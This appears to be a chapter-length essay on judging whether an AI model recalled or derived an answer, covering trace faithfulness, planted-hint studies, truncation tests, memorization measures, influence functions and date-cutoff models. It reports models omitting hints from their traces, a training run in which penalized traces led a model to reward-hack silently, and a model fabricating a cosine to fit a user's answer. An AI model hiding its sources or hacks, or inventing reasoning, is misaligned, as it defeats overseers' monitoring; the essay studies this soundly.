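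Users of closed models often get only part of this. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, a guide for programmers, each of Gemini's thought steps comes with an encrypted version of the model's reasoning state and sometimes a summary. Tool calls appear in the same list, in the order they happened. A user can therefore see that the model ran a search before it stated a lemma, but cannot read the raw trace. (A later section discusses the release of summaries in place of raw traces.)

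Tool logs are the most dependable part of the record because the software that runs the tools writes them, not the model. If the model opened a paper, the log contains the paper's address even if the model never mentions the paper. Investigators can search the log for that address, as in the check on Google's mathematics agent Aletheia, which a later section covers.

Failed attempts are harder to interpret. If a model produced a proof in only one of 200 attempts, it had probably not memorized the proof well. But a model may also reproduce a partly memorized text only occasionally, so a low success rate does not rule out retrieval. In a system with several agents, one agent may find a lemma on the web and pass it to another without its source. The second agent's trace would then look like a derivation from a lucky first idea.

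### Why a trace is not a recording

A model writes its own reasoning trace, using the same weights that produce its answer, whereas a phone recording a songwriting session works independently of the songwriters. Training shapes both the trace and the answer, so a model may learn to write traces that resemble careful work.

Training can push a model's traces towards what looks good even if the developer never grades them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper on using traces to oversee AI systems, considers a developer who rewards final answers that look good to a second model. Because the trace and the answer come largely from the same weights, the reward may also affect the trace in this way.

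A trace has an advantage over a voice memo because the model uses the trace to choose its next words, whereas a memo usually plays no part in composing the song. The trace may therefore have helped produce the answer, and an investigator can test this by cutting the trace short or changing it and seeing whether the answer changes.

A trace can be clear and complete without being faithful. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring traces for legibility (whether a person can follow them) and coverage (whether they contain all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). A textbook proof would score well on both, but it seldom reflects how anyone found the result.

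### Signs of recall

The clearest sign that an answer was recalled is that the model names a source. The investigator then has to find the source and check how much of the answer it contains, because a proof that cites Kummer's theorem may still be new. The model may also name the wrong source, as Michael Bolton apparently did on his work tape.

An unexplained jump is more ambiguous. Suppose a model needs a constant and writes 0.7315 with no calculation before it. It may have remembered the constant from a paper, or it may have calculated it without writing the steps down. The second explanation becomes less plausible as the calculation gets longer, so it helps to work out how many steps the jump skips.

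Dead ends in a trace are stronger evidence of generalization if the model uses what it learned from them. For example, it might find a counterexample to its first conjecture and then add exactly the condition that excludes it. If the model abandons three approaches and then writes out a finished proof that uses nothing from them, the false starts may be a habit from training. An investigator with access to the model can delete the false starts from the trace and check whether the model still finds the proof.

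On a hard problem, an answer is suspicious if it appears before any work, but not merely because it appears early in the trace. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, inspected traces from Nemotron-32B, a model trained to reason by reinforcement learning. It often reached the correct answer in the first fifth of the trace and spent the rest checking and reconsidering it. The investigator should therefore look at what comes before the answer, regardless of how much follows it.

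The strongest of the subtler signs is knowledge that the question did not supply and that no amount of skill could produce.

### The SWE-bench Verified audit

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a case of this kind. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks based on real repairs to open-source Python projects. The model receives the unrepaired code and a description of the problem, and must change the code to pass tests the model cannot see.

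OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details specific to one solution. For example, the tests for one task import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails.

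Such faults help expose recall, even though they make a benchmark worse at measuring skill, for the same reason as the hidden wrong options in multiple-choice tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests required a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its trace, "There is also `edit_only` parameter maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and Django did introduce it in version 4.1. GPT-5.2 then decided to implement the parameter because hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

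A programmer might guess the parameter's name, but not the release that introduced it. The model must have learned about the parameter from something written after the fix, probably Django's release notes. We can't tell whether it had also seen the fix itself, so it may have recalled the name but derived the code.

OpenAI quotes only this trace and does not report how many of the other 30 contained a similar remark. That count would have helped estimate how often a model reveals that it used something it learned in training.

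To measure contamination more widely, OpenAI relied on models' answers instead of their reasoning traces. It chose three models that do not write a trace before answering, and had GPT-5 question them for up to 15 turns per task. Given little more than a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the task description and the repair. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code word for word.

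OpenAI's example for GPT-5.2 is weaker. OpenAI describes the output as the exact repair, but the model put the new check before the code that looks for the username under another field name, so some valid logins would fail. The prompt also contained part of the task description, from which a programmer could guess most of the check.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise* that about 30% of its tasks are broken too.

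### Experiments with planted hints

To measure how often reasoning traces disclose the source of an answer, researchers need cases where the source is already known. They usually put a hint in the prompt, then check whether the model's answer follows the hint and whether the trace mentions it.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model's explanation mentions what influenced its answer, using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 sets of reasoning questions. In one version, the prompt began with worked examples whose correct answer was always option A. In another, the user suggested an answer, often a wrong one. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the answer the prompt favoured, and only one mentioned the feature that had misled the model.

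The models instead gave other reasons for their answers. One question asked whether it was plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". Without a misleading prompt, the model explained that the phrase refers to football's 18-yard box. When the prompt favoured "implausible", the model wrote that the phrase probably belonged to American football or golf. Someone who read only this explanation would think the model had made an honest mistake about sport.

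Those models came before models trained to reason at length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested two of these newer models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They asked each multiple-choice question with and without a hint. The hints included a professor's opinion, question metadata that contained an answer, and grading code that revealed the answer. The researchers counted a hint as used if the model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was present, and they corrected for switches that would have happened by chance. They then checked whether the trace acknowledged the hint.

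When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning trace disclosed it 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek R1. Both models disclosed hints less often on GPQA's graduate-level science questions than on the easier MMLU. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that disclosed it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

Further reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers made Claude disclose hints more often at first, but the disclosure rate levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA.

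### How much a silent trace is worth

These disclosure rates put a limit on what an investigator can conclude from a trace that mentions no source. Let d be the probability that a model discloses a source it has used. A model that used one then stays silent with probability 1 − d. A model that derived its answer cannot stay silent more than 100% of the time, so the likelihood ratio for a silent trace is at most

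P(silent | derived) / P(silent | retrieved) ≤ 1 / (1 − d)

With d = 0.25, the limit is 1 / 0.75, or about 1.3. With d = 0.39, it is 1 / 0.61, or about 1.6. If the investigator started from even odds, a silent trace would raise the probability of derivation to at most 57% in the first case and 62% in the second.

More traces from the same model that don't mention a source add little evidence that the model didn't use one, because whatever leads it to omit a source in one run will probably do so in the next.

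A trace that names a source for the answer is much stronger evidence than one that doesn't, and it favors recall over derivation. Suppose a model wrongly claims to remember 1% of the answers it derived (an invented figure) and names a source for 25% of the answers it recalled (d = 0.25). The likelihood ratio is then 0.01 / 0.25, or 0.04, which lowers the odds of derivation from even to 1 to 25.

A hint in the prompt is only a stand-in for a memory from training. A model can reread a hint and refer to it, but it may recall a lemma without any sign of where it came from. This suggests that models disclose training memories even less often than hints. On the other hand, some hints in the experiment amounted to cheating, which a model may have learned not to admit, and it has no such reason to hide that it remembers Django's release notes. Until someone measures disclosure for answers planted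 in training data, 25% and 39% only illustrate what d might be. They also come from models that were new in early 2025.

### Working backwards from an answer

Comparing prompts can show that a hint changed the answer, but not what happened inside the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku by building a simplified copy whose internal parts are easier to interpret, then tracing which parts contributed to each output.

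Researchers asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by five and round the result down. The model cannot easily calculate that cosine. When the user added that they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4, the model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, multiplied it by five and confirmed the answer of 4. Internal tracing showed that the model had got 0.8 by dividing the user's answer by five. If the angle is in radians, the cosine is about 0.76 and the correct answer is 3.

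This looks like a derivation from the cosine to the answer. An investigator could still have caught the backward working by checking the cosine, because the model had to invent a value to reach the suggested result. If the model had remembered a correct answer, the backward working would be harder to see, because the intermediate steps might all be true. A mathematician who already knows a theorem's proof can also present it as though each step suggested the next.

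A model's explanation of its reasoning can be wrong even when there is nothing to conceal. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model they studied added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the sum and the other computing its last digit. When asked how it had done this, the model described carrying the one. It probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations but developed its own method of adding separately during training. Asking a model afterwards whether it remembered a proof is therefore a poor substitute for the trace from the original run.

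### Cutting the trace short

Anyone who can edit a reasoning trace and have the model continue from it can test whether the answer depended on the written steps. This doesn't require following the model's internal workings, which outsiders can rarely do. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced several such tests.

Researchers have tested whether a model relies on its reasoning trace by cutting the trace off after each sentence and asking for the answer at once. If the model gives the same answer from the first sentence as from the whole trace, it did not need the rest. They also inserted a mistake into one step, such as a wrong product, and let the model continue. A model that relies on its written steps should carry the mistake through to its answer.

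When the researchers cut or corrupted the trace, the answer often changed on algebra word problems but hardly ever on easy science questions. On most of the tasks, larger models depended less on their traces than smaller ones.

Two further tests examined other explanations for why traces help. Replacing the trace with a row of dots of the same length did not help, so extra computing time alone was not the reason. Rewording the trace did not hurt performance, so the model was probably not relying on a code hidden in its choice of words.

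Liu and colleagues applied the truncation test to newer models, versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters that had been trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1. The models worked on 250 primary-school problems and a much harder set from the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025, each in 11 languages. The researchers kept the first part of each trace, varying the amount from none to all of it, then ended the reasoning there and had the model give a number.

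A correct answer from half a trace means little if that half already contains the answer. For each fraction r of the trace, the researchers therefore recorded a(r), the share of problems answered correctly, and g(r), the share of those correct cases in which the answer had already appeared in the text. They then averaged the rest over all cut-off points:

score = ∫₀¹ a(r) × (1 − g(r)) dr

The score is the average share of problems that the model got right before it had written down the answer. In English, the largest model scored 0.53 on the primary-school problems and 0.06 on the AIME problems. Its average accuracy over all cut-off points was 0.75 and 0.18, respectively.

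The score overstates how much the model can do without its trace, because it counts a correct answer even when the trace already contains every step but the last addition. The results with no trace are easier to interpret. In English, French, Chinese and other languages, the models got about 20% of the primary-school problems right on the first attempt without writing out any reasoning.

### Memory or silent calculation?

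A correct answer without a trace may come from memory or from a calculation inside the model. Memory is a real possibility because Wu and colleagues had found that Qwen2.5 models could complete many problems from another mathematics test. To separate the two explanations, Liu and colleagues took the primary-school problems that a model had solved without a trace in at least one of ten attempts. They changed one number in each problem so that the old answer would be wrong.

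In English, the three models still gave the old answer to 27–32% of the changed problems when they could not write a trace, and to 16–25% when they could. About 10% of the changed problems had the same answer as before, so these figures overstate memorization.

The researchers also reworded the problems without changing the numbers. The models solved between 70% and 86% of the reworded English problems without a trace, and nearly all of them with one. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models mostly recalculated their answers.

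Their evidence supports a weaker conclusion. A model could avoid repeating the old answer without finding the new one, for example by remembering the original answer, noticing the new number and guessing. They do not report how often the models got the changed problems right. The rewording results show that the models did not depend on the exact text, but a model that remembers a problem can still recognize it in other words.

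The test does show that a trace can make a model less dependent on memory. In all 11 languages, all three models gave the old answer less often when they could write out their working. A model's instant answer and its answer after a long trace may therefore have different origins, even if they are the same number.

### What happens when training penalizes the trace

Google has described what can go wrong when training acts on traces directly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that in one training run, a penalty for reward hacks, which are ways of earning a high grade without doing the task properly, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures from it.

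In this small run, which was not part of any released model, the penalty taught the model to write about hacking less but did not stop the hacking. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that tend to go with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

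By the formula for silent traces, a trace that didn't mention hacking favoured an honest solution by up to 1 / 0.112, or about 9 to 1, at the start of the run. By the end, the limit was 1 / 0.364, or less than 3 to 1. Someone who measured the model's openness early in training and relied on that figure later would have been far too confident that silent traces meant honest solutions.

A similar penalty could, by the same mechanism, teach a model to leave out its sources. If graders preferred proofs that look original, phrases such as "I recall that" might disappear from the traces even though the model still recalled material. No published experiment seems to have tested this.

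Developers can train on reasoning traces without knowing it. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models during reinforcement learning, and concluded that this probably had no substantial effect on how well people could monitor those models. An outside reviewer, in Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the added concern about the incident.

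Training can also make traces more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its trace carries information about its output. The stage improved monitoring for all three models tested, whose traces earlier training had made less informative. But a trace can predict the answer perfectly without revealing where the answer came from, as the trace with the invented cosine does for the answer of 4.

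An investigator should therefore ask the developer whether training ever rewarded or penalized the traces, and whether anyone measured disclosure in the finished model.

### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Training may also reduce how much reasoning a model needs to write out. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, examined models' ability to solve problems without a trace and their ability to control what the trace contains, both of which make traces less useful.

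Models with lower perplexity after pretraining, meaning they predicted text better, were better at solving problems without a trace. Some changes to the models' architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its trace. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring through traces to become harder as models become more capable.

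Whether a reasoning trace can be trusted became a pressing question with OpenAI's Astra. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reported that safety researchers thought it did less of its reasoning in visible text than earlier models. *Astra is hard to monitor* describes it as much better than its predecessor at working without a trace and at controlling what it writes in one. OpenAI attributed the change to greater capability and denied that the architecture caused it.

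Others suspect that architecture contributes. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a report that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its internal results through the same layers several times. Such a model can do more calculation before it writes the next token, so an unexplained jump in its trace could leave out more of that calculation.

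If a model could have worked out a step silently, the step's absence from the trace is weaker evidence that the model recalled the answer. The written steps are also weaker evidence that it derived the answer, because it may have had the answer before it wrote them.

### When the written steps are needed

Traces are most useful where a model cannot reach the answer without them. Nwadike and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Merrill and Sabharwal about an idealized version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. If this idealized transformer can write t(n) intermediate tokens for an input of length n, it can carry out any calculation that a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer, completes in t(n) steps. A search that takes thousands of dependent steps, far more than fit into a single pass, should therefore leave some written record unless the model already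 knows the result.

The AIME results fit this argument. The 32-billion-parameter model seldom found the answer to a competition problem before writing it down, although it often did so on primary-school problems. Difficulty depends on the model, so a newer system might find the answers to the same competition problems before writing them down. An investigator therefore has to run the truncation test on the model in dispute, with problems of similar difficulty.

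OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* also provides direct evidence that traces are informative. Monitors that read the trace did far better than monitors that saw only a model's actions and final outputs, and monitoring improved as traces became longer. In the hint experiments, by contrast, the traces that hid a hint were longer. The two results are compatible because the questions in the hint experiments were multiple-choice, and a model that already has an answer from a hint does not need its trace to find one.

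A model may need its trace to reach the answer and still be reciting that trace from memory. If it has memorized a long solution, it may be unable to skip to the end because each remembered line prompts the next. Cutting the trace short would then stop it from answering, just as it would stop a model that was deriving the solution. To help distinguish the two, an investigator can rewrite the first half of the trace in different notation and let the model continue. A model that was reciting may fail to continue, while one that was working from the meaning of the steps should be able to.

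A second check is to insert a mistake into the first half of the reasoning trace. If the model corrects the mistake without comment and arrives at the published constant, it may be following a remembered solution, although a careful mathematician would also correct the mistake. If the model carries the mistake through and reaches the wrong constant that follows from it, it was calculating from the written steps.

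## Testing whether the answer depended on the source

Editing a trace can show whether an answer depended on the model's written steps, but not whether it depended on a paper in the training data. The answer depended on the paper if the model would have answered differently without training on it. Courts approach this question by examining access and similarity, while memory tests measure what a model can recite. With small models, researchers can test the dependence directly by training some models with the paper and some without it.

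This test is better at showing that the model depended on the source than at ruling it out. If the answer disappears when the source is removed, the model depended on the source. If the answer remains, the model could have derived it, but it may still have recalled it when the source was there, as with 17 × 24.

### Training with and without the source

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned the question into a measurement. The counterfactual memorization of a text x is

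mem(x) = average score on x of models trained with x − average score on x of models trained without x

The score is the share of the text's tokens that a model predicts correctly, given the tokens before each one.

Suppose researchers train eight models, four of them on data that includes a paper with an unusual lemma. Those four predict 92%, 88%, 90% and 86% of the lemma's tokens, an average of 89%. The other four, trained without the paper, predict 58%, 62%, 64% and 60%, an average of 61%. This 61% is what a model can predict from its general knowledge of English and mathematics. The lemma's counterfactual memorization is the difference between the two averages, 0.89 − 0.61 = 0.28. If all eight models had scored 89%, it would be zero, even if they could all write out the lemma fluently.

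For each of three collections of text, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters. They trained each model on a random quarter of about two million documents, so each document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300. This meant they could use the same 400 models to score every document. Comparing just one model trained with a document and one trained without it would not have been enough, because training runs differ by chance.

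The most memorized texts were unusual, such as a news item written entirely in capital letters, which scored 0.65. Stock-market notices written from a template scored about 0.04, because every model's training data included many similar notices. More generally, documents with many near-duplicates tended to score lower.

Duplicates are a serious complication when the dispute is about one answer. If 50 websites carry a solution, removing one of them from the training data changes almost nothing, even if the model depends entirely on the other 49. To test whether the answer depended on the solution rather than on one web page, an investigator has to remove every copy, translation and rewording. The search of Olmo 3's training data showed that rewordings are common and hard to find.

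For a disputed proof, the natural score is how often a model finds the proof, not how well it predicts the wording. Suppose models trained with the source succeed in 30 attempts out of 100 and models trained without it succeed in 20. If having the source never makes an attempt fail, then

share of successes that needed the source = (0.30 − 0.20) / 0.30 = 1/3

The models would have found the other two-thirds anyway, though they may have recalled some of those too.

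This experiment would be extremely expensive for a frontier model because the developer would have to repeat pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning without the source, probably several times to average out chance. The random design that Zhang and colleagues used avoids a new run for each document, but each of their models was trained on only a quarter of the data. A developer is unlikely to leave out that much data when training its best model. Also, usually nobody knows which paper will be in dispute until training is over.

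### Estimating the effect without retraining

Influence functions are a way to estimate what removing a document would do without removing it. Researchers calculate how the finished model's weights would shift if the document had counted slightly less in training, and how that shift would change the loss on the answer:

influence of document d on answer a = ∇L(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

L is the loss, and the gradient ∇L(d) lists how fast the loss on d changes with each of the model's weights. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set rises as the weights move away from their final values. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to changes that would sharply raise that loss. A positive result means the document made the answer more probable.

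Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradient is (2, 1) for the answer, (3, −1) for one document and (0, 5) for another. Multiplying the matching entries of the answer's gradient and each document's gradient, then adding the products, gives 5 for both documents, so they look equally influential. But suppose also that changing the second weight raises the loss on the rest of the data ten times as much as an equal change to the first, so the second product counts for only a tenth as much. The first document then scores 6 − 0.1 = 5.9 and the second scores 0.5.

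The Hessian of a real model has a row and a column for every weight, so researchers have to approximate it. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used one such approximation on two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple math questions, each on two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or a linear equation. Ranking the whole training set for even one question would have taken about as much computation as pretraining, so they ranked a sample of 5 million passages, about 2.5 billion tokens.

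For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential passages 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the mathematical questions, it appeared twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. A search of part of the sample found passages containing the result of an intermediate step for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but these passages did not rank near the top.

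The passages that ranked highly often showed how to do the calculation. Formulas or code for the slope of a line appeared in the top 100 passages for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger. A passage that influenced one slope question also tended to influence others with different numbers, but most pairs of factual questions did not share influential passages in this way. Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models had learned procedures from many documents and did not retrieve the answers to these questions.

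They acknowledge that the models might have relied on rare documents that a sample of this size would miss, but think this unlikely for such elementary arithmetic. It is harder to dismiss the possibility that the answers were too common for the method to detect their influence. Millions of pages probably contain the fact that 3 × 7 = 21, and a model that had memorized it would depend very little on any one of them. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a later study of how models learn grammar, warns of this limitation, noting that influence functions may miss a group of redundant sentences if removing them matters only when all are removed. The shared influence of passages about slopes is therefore better evidence for a learned procedure than the absence of the answers.

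### What later tests found

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples. Models fine-tuned on harmless examples alone almost never gave harmful responses, so the harmful examples as a group must have caused the harmful responses. But when harmful examples made up 8% of the data, three influence methods traced a harmful response to a harmful example at most 21% of the time. Looking for the example with the most similar internal representation succeeded at least 96% of the time.

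Li and colleagues attribute the failures of influence functions to errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertainty about whether training had converged, and the fact that a model's weights can change a lot without much change in its behaviour. They did not test the approximation that Ruis and colleagues had used, and on arithmetic problems the same three methods were right at least 94% of the time. Their results give reason to distrust influence functions in general but do not refute the earlier study.

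*Under the Influence* (November 2026) comes closer to testing whether an answer depended on its source. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues trained small models on text with and without the sentences that could have taught a particular fact or rule of grammar, then checked whether influence functions picked out those sentences. They point out that earlier studies of pretraining, including that of Ruis and colleagues, had not isolated the material a model learned from.

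For a fact such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned both names, as well as sentences that mentioned only one if that name was rare enough. A model trained on Wikipedia got 20.5% of the facts reasonably supported by the text right, and the filtering lowered this by only 3.2 percentage points. Sometimes the filtering even helped. With "Warsaw" filtered out, a model could correctly predict Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic.

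Sindlinger and colleagues then looked only at the facts that the full model got right and the filtered one did not. For these facts, at most 26% of the ten highest-ranked sentences in the Wikipedia data mentioned both names. With one method, two-thirds mentioned only one. Influence functions worked much better on some grammar rules, where up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the relevant construction.

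*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* checked its influence scores by training 270 small models with different groups of sentences removed. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, removing the highest-scoring sentences hurt a model's grammar more than removing the same number at random. But the scores do not reliably predict how large the effect will be.

In a dispute, influence functions can suggest which documents to examine and perhaps which to leave out of a small retraining experiment. A low rank for the disputed paper is poor evidence that the model did not rely on it. The calculation requires the model's weights and training data, so for closed models only the developer can run it.

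### Looking for recall inside the model

An investigator could also look for a sign of recall in the model's internal activity, which would require no retraining and no access to the training data. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. Hong and colleagues reported in 2025 that a single direction in this space separates the points for questions that call for reasoning from the points for questions that call for memory. If so, an investigator could check where a disputed question falls along that direction.

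*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) tested whether this signal persists after further training. The study used Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, with 200 mathematics problems and 200 trivia questions of similar length. It calculated the direction at each layer by subtracting the average position of the trivia questions from that of the mathematics problems. In the best layer, this one direction sorted 99.75% of the questions correctly, matching a classifier that used all 1,024 dimensions.

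Nabi then examined a version of the model that someone else had trained further with reinforcement learning. A direction recalculated for this version still separated the two groups almost perfectly, but it differed from the original. The cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular, averaged 0.45 across the layers. An investigator who calibrated a detector on the original model might therefore get wrong readings from the later one.

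The larger difficulty is that the model's internal activity might reflect little more than the topic. A simple classifier using only the words in the questions was right 96% of the time, since mathematics problems and trivia questions use different vocabulary. Nabi therefore calls the second group "factual recall" and does not claim to have found a mechanism for reasoning.

The mathematics problems may also be mislabeled as "reasoning" questions. Some came from MATH-500, which earlier Qwen models could partly recite, so this model may have remembered some of the answers. Nabi also took his measurements at the end of each question, before the model had begun to answer. To be useful in a dispute, a detector would have to distinguish recalled answers from worked-out answers to the same kind of question, which requires examples whose origin is known.

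### Varying memorization on purpose

*Memory Dial* is a training method that could supply such examples. Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, train a family of models that have the same design and data but are under different pressure to memorize. Each model minimizes

(1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × sharpened loss

The sharpened loss divides the model's scores for possible next tokens by 0.1, which exaggerates the differences between them, before turning them into probabilities. This reinforces predictions the model is already fairly confident in, so the effect is strongest for text repeated in training. Training is ordinary at α = 0 and uses only the sharpened loss at α = 1.

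Zhang and Emami planted 50 questions from each of five benchmarks, with their answers, in the training data and held back 950 others. They tested six base models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Accuracy on the planted questions rose with α in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark, while accuracy on the held-back questions barely changed. Over the full range of α, the gain averaged about 21 percentage points for the largest model and 10 for the smallest.

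The designer of a recall test could run it on such a family and check whether its readings rise with α on the planted questions and stay level on the rest. They could also count how often traces from high-α models contain statements about remembering an answer. Those counts would begin to replace the invented likelihood ratios in the first section with measured ones.

There are three reasons for caution. Ordinary training already causes some memorization, so even the model with α = 0 has memorized some of its training data. The sharpened loss directly changes how confident a model is, which is what many memory tests measure, so a test might respond to the extra confidence rather than the memorization. The planted items were also short benchmark questions, which a model may store quite differently from a ten-page proof.

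### Keeping the source out

Software companies have long been able to avoid these problems by preventing the author from seeing the source. In a typical clean room, one team studies the existing program and describes what it does, without copying any of its code. A second team, which has never seen the program, writes a new one from the description. The companies record everything that passes from the first team to the second. If the new program resembles the old one, the second team could have copied it only through the description.

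*NEC v. Intel*, which a federal court in California decided in 1989, shows how a clean room can also serve as an experiment. The dispute was over microcode, the low-level instructions that carry out a processor's basic operations. An NEC engineer had studied Intel's microcode before writing NEC's, and parts of the two were similar. For the lawsuit, NEC had an outside engineer write microcode for the same task without seeing Intel's. His version had many of the same similarities to Intel's. The judge took this as strong evidence that the hardware and the task required those similarities, and ruled that NEC had not infringed Intel's copyright.

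The outside engineer served the same purpose as a model trained without the source. His work gave an estimate of how much similarity to expect without copying. That estimate was high, so the similarity between NEC's code and Intel's had a likelihood ratio close to 1 and was weak evidence of copying. NEC's own engineer plainly had access to Intel's code, and the clean-room version could not show which ideas he had taken from it, only that he could have arrived at similar code without them.

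A dispute in March 2026 raised the question of whether a language model can work in a clean room. Chardet is a widely used Python library that guesses which character encoding a file uses. Its maintainer, Dan Blanchard, rewrote it with Anthropic's Claude and released the new version under a much more permissive licence. The old licence required modified versions to stay under the same terms. Mark Pilgrim, who wrote the original library, objected that Blanchard had no right to change the licence because he knew the old code well.

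Blanchard agreed that he had not followed a traditional clean-room procedure, because he had maintained the library for years. He argued that the result mattered more than the procedure. He had started from an empty folder and told Claude not to draw on the old code, and a plagiarism detector found very little overlap between the new version and earlier ones.

These precautions kept the old code out of the working folder, but Claude may have been trained on it, since chardet's source code has been public for many years. An instruction not to use the code does not remove it from the weights. Low overlap is good evidence that the model did not recite the old program, but it does not show that the model would have designed the new one the same way without having seen the old one. Testing that would require repeating what NEC did, by giving the same instructions to a model that had never been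 trained on chardet.

Whether the licence change was lawful is a separate matter. Copyright protects the way a program is written, not the method it uses, so a rewrite could depend on the old program without infringing.

### Models that stop at a date

Removing a single library from the training data is difficult because copies of it appear in many places. Removing everything written after a certain date is simpler, at least in principle. If a model trained only on the older text arrives at a discovery first made after that date, it must have derived the discovery.

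Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a well-known version of this test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He suggested training a model on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could rediscover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 (张, 2026, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, in China's *Science and Technology Daily*). By 1911 Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, so the model would start with an important part of the answer.

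Several groups have built models of this kind, though all are small by current standards:

| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machina Mirabilis | 1900 | 3.3 billion | about 22 billion tokens |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, built Machina Mirabilis, a model trained only on pre-1900 text, to see whether it could arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. He described observations to it, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. According to 张, one of its answers was that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. It mostly failed, producing plausible sentences in the style of old physics books without following the physics. *Can an LLM Trained Only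 on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* gives the figures for the model's size and data.

Even the successes are hard to credit to the model alone, because a prompt can also give a model access to the source. Hla also gave it the thought experiment about a person in a lift that led Einstein towards general relativity, which Einstein came up with only in 1907. Someone who knows the answer can also reveal a lot just by choosing which observations to mention.

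In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) gave an easier task to models trained on text from before 1931. They showed the models a few short programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, and asked for new ones. With 100 attempts at each problem, these models solved far fewer problems than models of the same design trained on the modern web, but they improved slowly with size. One prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward. The model wrote the decoding function by copying the first function and changing a plus sign to a minus.

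The change is only one character, but it is unusually clear evidence that the model derived the answer. The model could not have seen the answer in a programming manual, and it made the change that undoes the encoding. A model trained on the web could produce the same line from memory, and nobody could tell from the output whether it had remembered the line or derived it.

### How later text gets in

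The argument depends on the training data containing no text from after the cutoff date. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, an earlier version of talkie answered Franklin Roosevelt and listed some of his laws. The released version still contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had filtered their data for anachronisms, but later text can get through such a filter because old books can have modern introductions and footnotes, and library catalogues can have wrong dates.

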